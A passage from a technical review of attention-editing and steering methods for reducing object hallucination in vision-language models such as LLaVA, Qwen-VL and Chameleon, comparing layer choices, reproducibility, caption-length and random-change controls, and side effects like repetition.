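The ranges rank in the same order on every model, and the ranking by CHAIR_I is the same. This is the best evidence that a choice of layers can carry over, because the four models have different projectors and Qwen-VL has a decoder from another family. The advantage of layers 5–32 over 5–18 is less certain. It exceeds the margin of error for independent samples only on LLaVA, and editing more layers also makes the total edit larger. The test doesn't include recall or F1, so the longer range may score better only because its captions mention fewer objects. Comparing layers 5–18 with 18–32 is fairer because the ranges are about equally long, and the middle layers do clearly better on every model except Qwen-VL.

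The paper specifies 500 images, so every score should be a multiple of 0.2. All the scores for layers 5–32 and for the unedited models are, but ten of the sixteen scores for the four ranges that did worse are not. The scores for those four ranges may be averages over several runs, or they may come from a different sample, which would make the gap between them and the scores for layers 5–32 less certain.

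The LLaVA results also conflict with the two earlier layer tests on that model. Editing only the first few layers lowered CHAIR_S by 22 points in Jiang and colleagues' test and by 28 in Xu and colleagues', but by only 2 here. Editing only the late layers did almost nothing in those tests but lowered the score by 19 points here. The only consistent result across the three papers is that editing layers 5 to 18 works well.

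The most likely explanation is that the best layers depend on the edit as well as on the model. AFIP may be stronger than the other two edits in the late layers, and its gate may leave many heads in the first layers unchanged. But the early edit must have some effect, because adding it to the edit of layers 5–32 worsens LLaVA's score from 16.8 to 28.9. An early edit that seems harmless alone can therefore make a later edit less effective.

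All four decoders have 32 layers, so the test can't show whether a good range would stay at the same layer numbers or the same relative depth in a model with a different number of layers. Scaled by relative depth, layers 5–18 would be roughly layers 4–16 in a 28-layer model.

### One window, but opposite directions

Wu and colleagues steer activations instead of editing attention. They collected examples in which the image contradicts either common knowledge, such as a photo of a blue banana, or the text, for instance by showing an apple when the prompt mentions an orange. At each layer, they fitted a linear model that predicts from the feed-forward output which source the answer will match. The fitted weights give one steering vector for each type of conflict.

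To choose the layers, they added these vectors to windows of four layers in LLaVA-1.5, with a stronger setting than usual to make the differences clear:

| Layers | Image against text, CHAIR_S | Image against knowledge, CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| 1–4 | runaway repetition | runaway repetition |
| 6–9 | runaway repetition | runaway repetition |
| 11–14 | 18.8 | 35.4 |
| 16–19 | 58.8 | 56.4 |
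| 21–24 | 56.8 | 55.8 |
| 26–29 | 55.8 | 57.2 |

In the first two windows, repetition rose to several hundred times its normal rate. A weaker push might have worked there, so the test doesn't rule out early layers. The lack of any effect from layer 16 onwards looks more informative because the push was strong. But the researchers used the same coefficients in every window, and internal vectors in models of this kind usually grow with depth, so a push that overwhelms layer 1 may have little effect at layer 26.

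Wu and colleagues then used layers 11–14 on three other models without testing other windows on them. With the strength tuned for each model, CHAIR_S fell from 57.6 to 35.8 on LLaVA-1.5, from 61.0 to 44.0 on Shikra, from 50.8 to 38.0 on Qwen-VL and from 52.6 to 36.0 on InstructBLIP. The window therefore works on all four, though another might work better on some of them. They tested only 7B models and warn that the best window may shift in deeper ones.

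The direction of the push didn't carry over. These are the CHAIR_S scores when they used only the image-against-text vector in layers 11–14:

| Model | Unedited | Towards the image | Towards the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6 | 36.6 | 67.8 |
| Shikra | 61.0 | 55.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8 | 53.8 | 41.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.6 | 49.4 | 38.4 |

On Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP, shifting attention towards the text reduced false objects more than shifting it towards the image, but it also made InstructBLIP's captions more repetitive. Copying both the layers and the direction from LLaVA would have made Qwen-VL slightly worse.

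Extra attention to the image doesn't always fail on Qwen-VL. AFIP boosts image attention, and it lowered that model's score from 28.2 to 16.6. The two papers report very different baselines for Qwen-VL, 50.8 and 28.2. They probably used different versions of the model or different prompts, so a shared model name is weak evidence that two papers tested the same thing.

### Larger models and other projectors

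The simplest change is to a larger model in the same family. On the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, Jiang and colleagues kept their band at layers 5–18, Xu and colleagues moved theirs to about layers 8–24, and AFIP's range extends to the last layer, with a CHAIR_S of 18.4. All three choices cut CHAIR_S by about half or more, but none of these papers compares different ranges on that model. The success of such different bands suggests that the 13B model tolerates imprecise boundaries, but it doesn't show which boundaries are best.

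The evidence is mixed on whether the best choice of layers depends on the projector. AFIP's layer ranges ranked in the same order on MiniGPT-4, which compresses its image tokens, as on LLaVA-1.5. But adding the first two layers to PAI's edit barely changed MiniGPT-4's results, while it removed all of Shikra's improvement. These models also differ in their training, so neither comparison isolates the projector's effect.

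Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hallucinations Live*, isolated the projector's effect by changing only that part of the model. They started from LLaVA-1.6, froze its image encoder and decoder, and trained two new projectors for 2,000 steps on the same 50,000 captioned images. One was an ordinary two-layer network. The other used vector quantization, which replaces each image vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. They then switched off the whole attention step in layer 0 and counted how often each model answered yes on POPE.

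The yes-rate fell from 85.5% to 14.1% with the codebook and from 13.7% to 8.7% with the ordinary network. The decoder weights were identical, so the projector alone can change how much a model depends on a particular layer.

The size of the contrast is less reliable, because the version with the ordinary network already answered no to most questions and its yes-rate had little room to fall. Both models also performed poorly after such short training. When a larger-codebook version of the quantized model wrote captions, over half the objects it mentioned were not in the image, and it named only 11% of the objects present.

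### A different decoder

Layer 0 matters far more in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model with a different decoder, than in LLaVA-1.6. When Hegde and colleagues switched off that layer's attention, POPE accuracy fell by 34.3 points in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.7 points in LLaVA. Both models receive continuous image vectors, so the codebook can't explain the gap. Switching off a layer's attention is far harsher than boosting its attention to the image, but an edit that includes layer 0 is still riskier on Qwen2.5-VL than the LLaVA results suggest.

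*Self-Correction Inside the Model* (Fu, 2026) compares the later layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with those of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Fu added a small trained module that lets each layer from the 16th onwards retrieve information from earlier layers. For each text or image token, the module compares the current internal state with that token's earlier states and mixes some of them back in. The weights in this mixture show which layers the module draws on most.

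Fu examined POPE questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly and the module corrected. Most of the weight went to layers 19–21 and 24–25, while layers 16–18, 22–23 and 26–28 received almost none. Fu numbers the model's 28 layers from 1, so these numbers are one higher than in a count from 0. The two heavily weighted groups lie roughly two thirds and seven eighths of the way through the decoder. If an attention edit worked best in the same layers, no single continuous band of layers would match them.

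For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Fu's main text reports no consistent concentration, while the appendix reports that the module mostly used intermediate layers. These accounts contradict each other, although both describe the pattern as entirely different from Qwen2.5-VL's. The module also can't retrieve anything from before layer 16, so it overlaps with the band of layers 5–18 only at layers 16–18, and its results can't be used to confirm or refute that band.

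This comparison has other limits as evidence about attention editing. The module retrieves whole internal states, which combine text and image information, so its weights don't measure attention to image tokens. It also improved accuracy only slightly on POPE's adversarial split, from 79.8% to 80.1% on LLaVA and from 83.4% to 84.0% on Qwen2.5-VL. A layer that the module uses often may therefore contribute little to the answer.

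Fu's tests of older methods show more clearly that a method's effect can differ between models. DoLa, which compares the word scores of the last layer with those of earlier layers, left LLaVA's perception score on MME almost unchanged (1,484 without it and 1,485 with it) but lowered the score of the newer Qwen2.5-VL from 1,689 to 1,403. DAMO, which carries information forward from layer to layer, gained 11 points on LLaVA and lost 8 on Qwen2.5-VL. Neither method edits attention weights, but both rely on assumptions about what different layers do.

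### Images as discrete tokens

The layers that matter shift most in models that turn images into discrete tokens. Chameleon and VILA-U, for example, represent an image as entries from a codebook, much as they represent text as entries from a vocabulary. Hegde and colleagues studied 25 vision-language models, including several of this kind, and found that the first two layers strongly affected some models' answers.

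In VILA-U, they switched off the attention step of one layer at a time and measured the change in POPE accuracy:

| Layer switched off | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | +4.2 |
| 1 | +11.6 |
| 2 | −10.7 |
| 4 | −4.5 |
| 8 | no effect |
| 16 | no effect |

VILA-U and LLaVA-1.5 both have decoders derived from Vicuna, but in this test on VILA-U, editing layers 0 and 1 helped, while editing layers 8 and 16 had no effect. The effect also reverses sign between layers 1 and 2, so editing a band that covered both would combine a helpful change with a harmful one.

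Neighbouring layers in Chameleon have opposite effects as well. The unedited model answered yes to 22.3% of the POPE questions, far below the 50% for which yes is correct. Switching off layer 0 lowered this to 9.8%, while switching off layer 1 raised it to 66.2%. Layer 1 therefore appears to push the model strongly towards no. The 66.2% rate is closer to 50%, but the answers aren't necessarily more accurate, since the model may be answering yes to the wrong questions.

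VILA-U's captions improved too. Switching off layer 0 lowered CHAIR_S from 35.8 to 17.6, but the captions became half as long and named fewer of the objects present. When the researchers cut the original captions to the length of the edited ones, the edit still lowered CHAIR_I from 9.5 to 7.1, which is most of the drop measured before correcting for length.

Even among models with discrete tokens, the pattern doesn't always hold. Hegde and colleagues tested for three properties, all of which a model needed to pass: an early disturbance of the image spreads to later layers, early attention to the image is strong, and added noise switches image vectors to the wrong codebook entry. Five published models passed, three of which share Chameleon's decoder. Four others that use discrete tokens, UniTok, Show-o, SEED-LLaMA and Emu3, failed. Switching off layer 0 in Emu3 lowered POPE accuracy by 30.9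 points, much as it did in Qwen2.5-VL.

The researchers also tried to reverse the pattern in VILA-U by training a new projector that supplied continuous image vectors. After 2,000 steps, the early disturbance still spread through the decoder, and the yes-rate had risen from 81% to 99%. They conclude that VILA-U's training had built the pattern into the decoder's weights, though longer training might have removed it. In their LLaVA experiment, however, a new projector alone made an unchanged decoder depend on layer 0. Knowing the projector or the original language model is therefore not enough to predict which layers matter.

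Someone who reused LLaVA's layer range, 5–18, on VILA-U would miss the layers with the largest effects in these tests. But the tests remove a layer's entire attention step, including attention to text, so they don't show whether extra attention to the image in layers 0 and 1 would help or harm these models.

### Matching heads by number

Individual heads are harder to compare across models than layers. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, looked for heads that predict wrong answers in three text-only models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. For each head, van Dijk measured how far its attention departs from an even spread over the text:

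$$D = \log T - H(P),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $P$ is the head's attention distribution and $H(P)$ is its entropy. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0, and one that attends to a single token scores $\log T$. A simple classifier then used these scores to predict whether the answer was right, with a penalty that encouraged it to ignore most heads.

No head with the same layer and head number appeared in the selections for all three models, and only a few appeared for two. This is a very strict test, because the order of heads within a layer has no meaning. A layer adds up the contributions of its heads:

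$$\sum_h A_h V_h W_h ,$$

where $W_h$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to head $h$. Exchanging heads 3 and 17, along with all their weights, leaves the sum and therefore the model's answers unchanged. In models where several heads share keys and values, the same is true of whole groups. Two separately trained models could contain heads with the same function and still give them different numbers.

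Chance alone would produce almost no matches. Suppose three models each have 1,024 heads and the classifier picks 5% of them in each. If the heads are numbered arbitrarily, the expected number of positions picked in all three is $1{,}024 \times 0.05^3$, or about 0.13. We would therefore expect no overlap even from models that detect errors in the same way.

The selection was also unstable within each model. No head was selected for all four question sets that van Dijk used. When van Dijk removed the 50 most influential heads from the classifier for Llama-3.2-3B, its AUROC on one set rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. Many heads evidently carry similar information, so the classifier can use one without the others.

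Relative depth is a better basis for comparison. Van Dijk divided each decoder into thirds and counted where the selected heads lay:

| Part of the decoder | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 15.5% | 33.8% | 28.1% |
| Middle third | 53.5% | 46.3% | 35.9% |
| Last third | 31.0% | 20.0% | 35.9% |

The middle third of the layers has the largest share of predictive heads in Llama and Mistral, but in Qwen3 these heads are spread almost evenly, so even this coarse pattern carries over only in part. The classifier detects errors but doesn't correct them, so the heads it uses to predict errors may play no part in causing them.

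Matching by number makes more sense for models that come from the same checkpoint. Anole, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Chameleon, so its heads started with the same weights in the same positions. A list of heads chosen for one might work for the other, although fine-tuning could have changed what some of them do.

### Newer designs

Some newer models depart from the design in which an image enters once and then passes through a stack of similar layers. Qwen3-VL, for example, feeds visual features into several decoder layers. An edit before one of these layers would act on image tokens that don't yet contain the later features, so a band of layers chosen for LLaVA might start too early.

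The published results don't settle whether this matters in practice. Jiang, Wu and colleagues found the heads that drive false-premise errors mainly in the middle and deep layers of all five models they studied, including Qwen3-VL-8B. That gives no sign of a radically different layout, but these errors involve misleading questions, not captions. Fu reports that the retrieval module also improved Qwen3-VL-8B's scores, but specifies the module's layers only for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA. Neither paper compares ranges of layers for an attention edit on Qwen3-VL.

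Only every fourth layer of Qwen3.5-4B has ordinary attention weights. A band of 14 layers, like the one Jiang and colleagues chose for LLaVA, would therefore include only three or four that an attention edit could change.

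## Do the reported gains survive controls, and what do they cost?

The researchers who designed the edits reported most of the gains described so far. Those gains are more convincing if other researchers can reproduce them, and if shorter captions or random changes of the same size don't produce the same gains. PAI has the most independent results, because later papers often compare their own methods with it.

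### PAI in other researchers' hands

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi and colleagues reran PAI with its official code. This table sets their CHAIR_S scores, before and after the edit, beside the ones Liu and colleagues published:

| Model | Liu and colleagues, greedy | Rerun, greedy | Rerun, beam search | Rerun, nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.6 → 24.8 | 51.6 → 34.5 | 52.0 → 33.5 | 53.0 → 42.0 |
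| Shikra | 51.2 → 37.6 | 53.0 → 49.9 | 44.2 → 48.0 | 54.4 → 50.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.8 → 26.3 | 30.6 → 29.3 | 31.6 → 31.8 | 30.4 → 28.6 |

The improvement holds up on LLaVA-1.5. With greedy decoding it is 17 points instead of 22, and F1 rises slightly, from 75.1 to 76.0. The improvement nearly disappears on the other two models. With greedy decoding, the gains of 3 points on Shikra and 1 point on MiniGPT-4 could easily be due to chance, and with beam search Shikra's score got worse.

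The rerun used its own random set of 500 COCO images and a slightly different prompt. Neither difference should matter much, because the edited and unedited runs used the same images and prompt. The strength setting is a likelier cause, at least for Shikra. The paper doesn't list the $\alpha$ used in the rerun, but in Liu and colleagues' own test a strength of 0.5 lowered Shikra's score by only 5 points, while 0.6 lowered it by 19. A strength a little below 0.5 would roughly reproduce the rerun on both LLaVA and Shikra. It wouldn't explain the MiniGPT-4 result, because every strength from 0.1 upwards lowered that model's score by more than 6 points in the original test. A single score from 500 captions would be a multiple of 0.2, but the three edited scores under greedy decoding aren't, so they may be averages over several runs.

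Other researchers had more success with Shikra. PAI lowered its score by about 20 points in both Jiang and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' comparisons. The weak result in the rerun is therefore more likely to come from its settings than from a flaw in the original experiment. For LLaVA-1.5-7B there are enough comparisons to line up:

| Comparison | Unedited | With PAI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
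| Jo and colleagues (128 tokens) | 56.2 | 25.6 | 30.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 53.0 | 24.2 | 28.8 |
| Qian and colleagues | 52.2 | 28.8 | 23.4 |
| Zheng and Zhang | 47.6 | 24.3 | 23.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 46.6 | 24.8 | 21.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 49.8 | 29.8 | 20.0 |
| *HaloProbe* | 51.6 | 34.5 | 17.1 |
| Lei and colleagues (128 tokens) | 56.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 |

Seven of the eight drops are well beyond sampling error. The exception is the comparison where Lei and colleagues kept PAI's default settings. PAI's effect on this model is therefore repeatable, but only if $\alpha$ is set specifically for that model.

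In *Focus Matters*, Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026) ran both PAI and Jiang and colleagues' middle-band edit, apparently on LLaVA-1.5-7B. CHAIR_I was 13.3 without an edit, 9.6 with PAI and 7.9 with the middle-band edit. Jiang and colleagues had reported a larger drop, from 15.6 to 6.7, but the new result is useful confirmation because many papers copy the middle-band scores from the original paper.

By contrast, *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a caption test in which PAI lowered CHAIR_S only from 68.1 to 67.5. But the unedited CHAIR_I was 52.4, meaning over half of the objects mentioned were counted as false. Other papers report about 13 to 18% for LLaVA-1.5. The scoring or set-up must have been very different, so this result is weak evidence about PAI.

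### Shorter captions

A caption that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. The most detailed test of this effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B is in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026). Their method does more than edit attention. They looked for heads whose attention to the image drops around false objects, switched off candidates one at a time, and kept the 32 whose removal most affected the probability of the false words. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, for those heads only. While the model writes, a second component lowers the scores of object words whenever the 32 heads together put less than 8% of their attention on the image.

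On 400 images not used to choose the heads, CHAIR_S fell from 37.0 to 23.0. The captions also shrank from 61 to 30 words, and recall fell from 78% to 70%. Training had rewarded COCO's short human captions, which probably explains much of the brevity.

Sandhu and colleagues then gave every method the same token limit. They included SPIN, which switches off the heads that attend least to the image at each step. Each cell gives CHAIR_S and the average number of words:

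| Token limit | Unedited | SPIN | Adapter and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0 / 49.5 | 30.3 / 48.8 | 21.5 / 27.9 |
| 80 | 36.5 / 60.8 | 36.8 / 58.4 | 23.0 / 29.6 |
| 128 | 51.3 / 84.2 | 47.5 / 78.2 | 21.5 / 43.7 |

With a 64-token limit, the method still lowers CHAIR_S from 28.0 to 21.5. The researchers take this as evidence that the token limit alone doesn't explain the gain, and they point out that the reduction grows with the limit, from 23% at 64 tokens to 58% at 128. But even under the same 64-token limit, the edited captions are little more than half as long as the unedited ones.

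Comparing across rows matches caption length more closely. The edited captions with a 128-token limit average 44 words and score 21.5, while the unedited captions with a 64-token limit average 50 words and score 28.0. The difference is 6.5 points, compared with 30 when both have a 128-token limit, so more than three quarters of the gap disappears once the captions are of similar length. The match isn't perfect, because the 64-token limit cuts off many of the unedited captions and the edited ones are still slightly shorter.

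Caption length also affects CHAIR_I, even though it is a share of the objects mentioned, because the later parts of a caption contain more of the false objects. Lowering the limit from 128 to 64 tokens reduced the unedited model's CHAIR_I from 17.9 to 10.7. The edited captions at 128 tokens scored 9.2, only slightly better than the unedited model's shortened captions. An edit that shortens captions can therefore appear to improve both CHAIR scores.

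SPIN did worse than the unedited model at 64 and 80 tokens and better at 128, where its captions were also six words shorter. All three differences are within sampling error. Sandhu and colleagues claim this result only for their own set-up, not for SPIN in general.

These results don't show that PAI or the middle-band edit works only by shortening captions. On LLaVA-1.5, their F1 stays close to the unedited model's, although recall falls by several points. But the problem was much larger when Qian and colleagues ran PAI on Qwen-VL-Chat. A simple remedy is to cut each unedited caption to the length of the edited one before scoring both, as Hegde and colleagues did on VILA-U.

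### Random changes of the same size

An edit might also help merely by disturbing the model. To test this, researchers can make an equally large change in a random place and see how much of the gain remains.

Kim and colleagues' method works in the image encoder, before the decoder receives anything. They found that attention in the encoder is spread out at first, becomes concentrated on a few image tokens in the middle layers, and then spreads out again. In those middle layers (11 to 17 of 24 for LLaVA-1.5), their method takes the quarter of the tokens that receive the least attention and replaces their value vectors with the average value vector of the image. It leaves that layer's attention weights alone. For the control, they replaced the values of a different quarter of the tokens in the same layers:

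| Tokens changed | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45.0 | 13.3 |
| random quarter | 39.6 | 12.6 |
| most attended quarter | 42.4 | 18.1 |
| least attended quarter | 30.8 | 9.6 |

The random change lowered CHAIR_S by 5 points, more than a third of the full method's improvement. The rest of that improvement depends on choosing the right tokens. The same random change had almost no effect in the earlier or later encoder layers, so a random change can look useful if it is made in a sensitive layer.

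In the row for the most attended tokens, CHAIR_S improved by almost 3 points while CHAIR_I got worse by 5. Fewer captions contained a false object, but a larger share of the objects mentioned were false, which can happen when the captions mention fewer objects overall. CHAIR_S is therefore unreliable on its own, because it can improve slightly even when the most useful part of the image is damaged.

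Kim and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty in the difference by repeatedly resampling the images and comparing both versions on each image. The lead over random tokens was 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 5.6 to 12.0. The margin of error is therefore 3.2 points, about half the 6 points expected from comparing two independent samples. Other papers could report the same kind of interval without generating more captions.

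The opposite test doubled the contribution of the least attended tokens, which raised CHAIR_S by 5.7 points more than an equally large boost to random tokens did. Removing the least attended tokens' individual values and amplifying them have opposite effects, which is good evidence that these tokens contribute to the errors.

Gong and colleagues' method, IVE, improved scores much more than random changes did. IVE adjusts the value vectors of image tokens in the decoder. It multiplies a token's value by 1.10 if attention to it has just risen, and slightly reduces the value if the token has dominated for several steps. This is meant to correct relation errors, such as saying that a man is riding an ox when he is ploughing with it. On the yes-or-no part of Reefknot, a test of relations, IVE raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 64.4 to 67.2. Changing the same number of random tokens gave 64.5, and random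 changes of the same size gave 64.6, so almost all the improvement depended on which tokens IVE selected.

Both controls concern value vectors, not attention weights. The closest evidence for attention heads is that Yang, Li and colleagues and Jiang, Wu and colleagues edited random heads and found little effect. Sandhu and colleagues trained an adapter on 32 random heads in the same layers, and CHAIR_S stayed at 40.0, the unedited score. The adapter for the chosen heads reached 10.0 in that experiment but 26.5 on the 400 images of the main test. That gap is too large to be chance, so something else probably differed between the two experiments.

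A boost like PAI's would need its own control. A researcher could calculate the boost for every image token as usual and then shuffle the boosts among the tokens. The model would still attend much more to the image, but the extra attention would no longer be concentrated on the tokens that PAI boosts most. If the shuffled version worked equally well, the gain wouldn't depend on which image tokens receive the largest boosts.

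### What the contrastive part contributes

PAI combines its attention edit with contrastive decoding, so criticism of contrastive decoding could apply to PAI too. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), Yin, Si and Wang argued that contrastive decoding's improvements on POPE come from two side effects, pushing answers in one direction and making random sampling behave almost like greedy decoding.

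Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the best-known version, shows how both can happen. It runs the model again on a noisy copy of the image, doubles the original scores and subtracts the noisy ones. Suppose "yes" scores 0.85 higher than "no", which gives "yes" a probability of 70%. If the noisy image makes both answers equally likely, the subtraction doubles the lead to 1.7 and raises the probability to 85%. A model that samples its answers will now pick "yes" more often, but greedy decoding would have picked it every time without a second run. VCD also discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the top word, so if the model gives one answer a probability of 95%, the other is removed.

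The subtraction can also push every answer in the same direction. If the noisy image makes the model lean towards "no" by the same amount on every question, the subtraction adds that amount to the score for "yes" each time, whatever the picture shows. This can help a model that says yes too rarely. In *HaloProbe*'s POPE test on COCO, unedited LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 78.7%. Since half the answers should be yes, it must have said yes only about 42% of the time. A uniform push towards yes could therefore raise its F1 without improving how well it sees the picture.

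The newer comparisons fit this criticism. In Gong and colleagues' POPE results, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on the random split from 81.3% to 86.3%, but the LLaVA-1.5 paper reports 87.3% without any edit. Kim and colleagues started from a stronger baseline with greedy decoding, and VCD lowered its F1 on the popular split from 84.3% to 80.9%. VCD also increased hallucination in Sandhu and colleagues' captioning test, where CHAIR_I rose at all three token limits, for example from 17.9 to 19.5 at 128 tokens.

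With $\gamma = 1.1$, PAI subtracts only a tenth of the scores from its image-free run, whereas VCD subtracts the noisy scores in full. In the example above, PAI would raise the probability of "yes" only from 70% to 72%. PAI's largest improvements also come from greedy decoding, which always picks the top word, so making that word more probable changes nothing. The effect on sampling therefore can't explain the drop in LLaVA's false objects. Jiang and colleagues' edit supports this, because it lowers LLaVA's CHAIR_S by about as much without a second run.

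The criticism matters more for PAI's 1-point gain on POPE, which a slight shift towards one answer could produce. It also matters more where the subtraction accounts for much of the gain, as in PAI's results on MiniGPT-4 captions and Lei and colleagues' results on POPE.

Even without the subtraction, a yes-or-no result can still be unreliable, because an attention edit can itself shift the balance of answers, as ACG did on LLaVA. Comparing the share of yes answers before and after an edit would reveal such a shift.

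### Settings chosen on the test images

If researchers pick the best of several settings using the same images they report results on, the reported score will be slightly too good. Suppose five settings all have a true CHAIR_S of 25. Each score from 500 captions has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the best of five independent scores would be about 2 points too low on average. The effect is smaller when all five are tested on the same images, because their scores then rise and fall together. Such tuning can easily produce a lead of 1 or 2 points over a rival method, but not a drop of 20 points.

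The papers by Liu and colleagues, Lei and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues do not rule this out. In the paper by Jiang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B has identical scores (25.0 and 76.1) in the main comparison, the test of layer bands and the test of strengths, so all three almost certainly used the same 500 captions.

Kim and colleagues avoided the problem when choosing layers, though in the encoder, by using a rule that doesn't depend on hallucination scores. The rule measures how concentrated attention is in each layer and starts the edit at the first layer where the rise in concentration exceeds the average rise in the early layers by more than two standard deviations. The edit covers 30% of the encoder's depth. This gives layers 11 to 17 in both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, 17 to 26 in Qwen2.5-VL and 9 to 15 in InternVL-2.5.

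The boundaries it finds are reasonable but not always the best. Shortening the range by one layer at each end raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S only from 30.8 to 33.0, and lengthening it by the same amount raised the score to 32.0. On Qwen2.5-VL, the longer range improved the score from 29.8 to 26.0. Nobody seems to have tested a similar rule for the decoder layers that PAI and its successors edit, but it would suit those methods because it needs no labelled captions.

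Gong and colleagues chose IVE's settings on separate validation questions and fixed them before testing. They also tried one shared configuration on three models. These are the scores on the yes-or-no part of Reefknot:

| Model | Unedited | Shared settings | Settings for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 56.3 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.1 | 73.4 | 74.8 |

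With the same settings for every model, the method keeps 50% to 60% of the improvement it achieves when tuned for each one. Few studies measure this loss directly, and it is considerable even for an edit that changes values by only about 10%.

The sensitivity tests in the same paper are harder to believe. IVE compares current attention with a moving average, and one setting fixes how much weight the average gives to older steps. On LLaVA-1.5, changing that weight from 0.09 to 0.10 should barely alter the average, but it raised one of the two error rates from 31.1% to 32.1%. In all nine sweeps, the setting chosen on the validation questions also had the lowest value of that error rate on the test questions. Either validation results predict test results remarkably well, or the test results influenced the choice.

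### Less to gain on newer models

Newer models make fewer of these errors before any edit. In *HaloProbe*, with greedy decoding and no edits, CHAIR_S was 24.8 for Qwen3-VL, 31.6 for InternVL3.5 and 51.6 for LLaVA-1.5. Unedited Qwen3-VL therefore scores about as well as LLaVA-1.5 does with PAI in Liu and colleagues' results, and its F1 of 74.6 is also similar.

The paper applied no attention edit to these two models, so it doesn't show whether PAI would help them. Kim and colleagues' encoder edit, which they ran with the same 25% of tokens on four models, suggests that gains may shrink:

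| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0 → 30.8 | 13.3 → 9.6 | 74.2 → 74.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.0 → 32.2 | 11.8 → 9.9 | 75.3 → 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4 → 29.8 | 7.6 → 6.9 | 75.5 → 75.9 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 28.6 → 27.8 | 7.1 → 6.9 | 76.3 → 76.3 |

CHAIR_S fell by almost a third on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but by only 5% on Qwen2.5-VL and 3% on InternVL-2.5. The last two drops amount to eight and four fewer captions with hallucinated objects, out of 500. Lower baselines alone don't explain the smaller drops, because the percentages are already relative to each model's baseline.

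This may be partly because the settings suit LLaVA. When Kim and colleagues replaced 35% of the tokens instead of 25%, CHAIR_S fell to 26.8 on Qwen2.5-VL and 26.0 on InternVL-2.5, with almost no change in F1. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same increase cut F1 from 74.1 to 70.4. The newer models apparently tolerate a stronger edit, so testing them with the LLaVA setting would underestimate the method's benefit.

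CHAIR also counts some objects as false that are in the picture but missing from COCO's labels. As models improve and real errors become rarer, these objects make up a larger share of the score, and no edit should remove them. But HaloProbe's method, which selects or rewrites captions from outside the model, roughly halved CHAIR_S on both Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. The method was trained on CHAIR's labels, so it may have learned some of their mistakes, but the halving makes it unlikely that most of the errors CHAIR counts on these models are impossible to correct.

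Results for edits to attention itself are few and mixed. When Gong and colleagues ran PAI on Qwen2.5-VL, F1 on POPE's adversarial split rose from 82.0% to 84.4%, but the Reefknot score rose only from 72.1 to 72.6. On captions, PAI lowered CHAIR_S by 6 to 7 points on Qwen2-VL, as did Lei and colleagues' method on Qwen3.5-4B. These drops are useful but much smaller than the drops of 20 points or more that made attention editing look so effective on LLaVA-1.5.

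### Repetition

An appendix to *HaloProbe* compares LLaVA-1.5-7B's greedy captions of 500 COCO images with and without an attention edit to measure the edit's effect on repetition. The appendix describes the edit only as "attention intervention" and doesn't give the method or its strength, so the results can't be attributed to PAI or any other specific method.

| Measure | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
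| Average length in tokens | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Different tokens per caption | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Redundant pairs of tokens | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Longest repeated passage, in tokens | 3.2 | 7.0 |

A pair of neighbouring tokens is redundant if the same pair has already appeared in the caption. In "a red bus and a red car", the second "a red" is redundant, so one of the six pairs is redundant. The edit raised the share of redundant pairs by 64%. The appendix also reports that the share of repeated pairs rose by 57% and that the diversity of pairs fell by 6.6%. The paper defines diversity as 1 minus the redundant share, so the fall in diversity isn't separate evidence.

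Some edited captions broke down into repetition. In one published example, the model describes a pan of food and then repeats "rice and rice pilaf with" dozens of times. If the other captions kept their length, about six captions that looped until the 512-token limit would explain the whole increase in average length. They could also explain most of the increase in the longest repeated passage, but only about a sixth of the increase in redundant pairs, so milder repetition must also be fairly common.

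Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest one possible reason. They found that attention moves less far across the image from one word to the next with PAI than without it, on both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. PAI strengthens a head's existing preferences wherever the logits are positive, so the model may keep describing the same patches. No experiment has tested this link directly.

Editing attention doesn't always make the text much harder to read. AD-HH, which changes only 20 heads and only at some steps, barely lowered the grades people gave for writing quality.

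### Effects on other tasks

An edit that suits captions can also interfere with tasks that depend on reading or reasoning. Gong and colleagues ran PAI on four categories of MME, each with a maximum score of 200:

| Model | Commonsense | Calculation | Translation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.9 → 91.4 | 105.0 → 106.5 | 97.5 → 91.5 | 67.5 → 56.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 117.9 → 120.7 | 40.0 → 47.0 | 92.5 → 89.0 | 55.0 → 51.5 |
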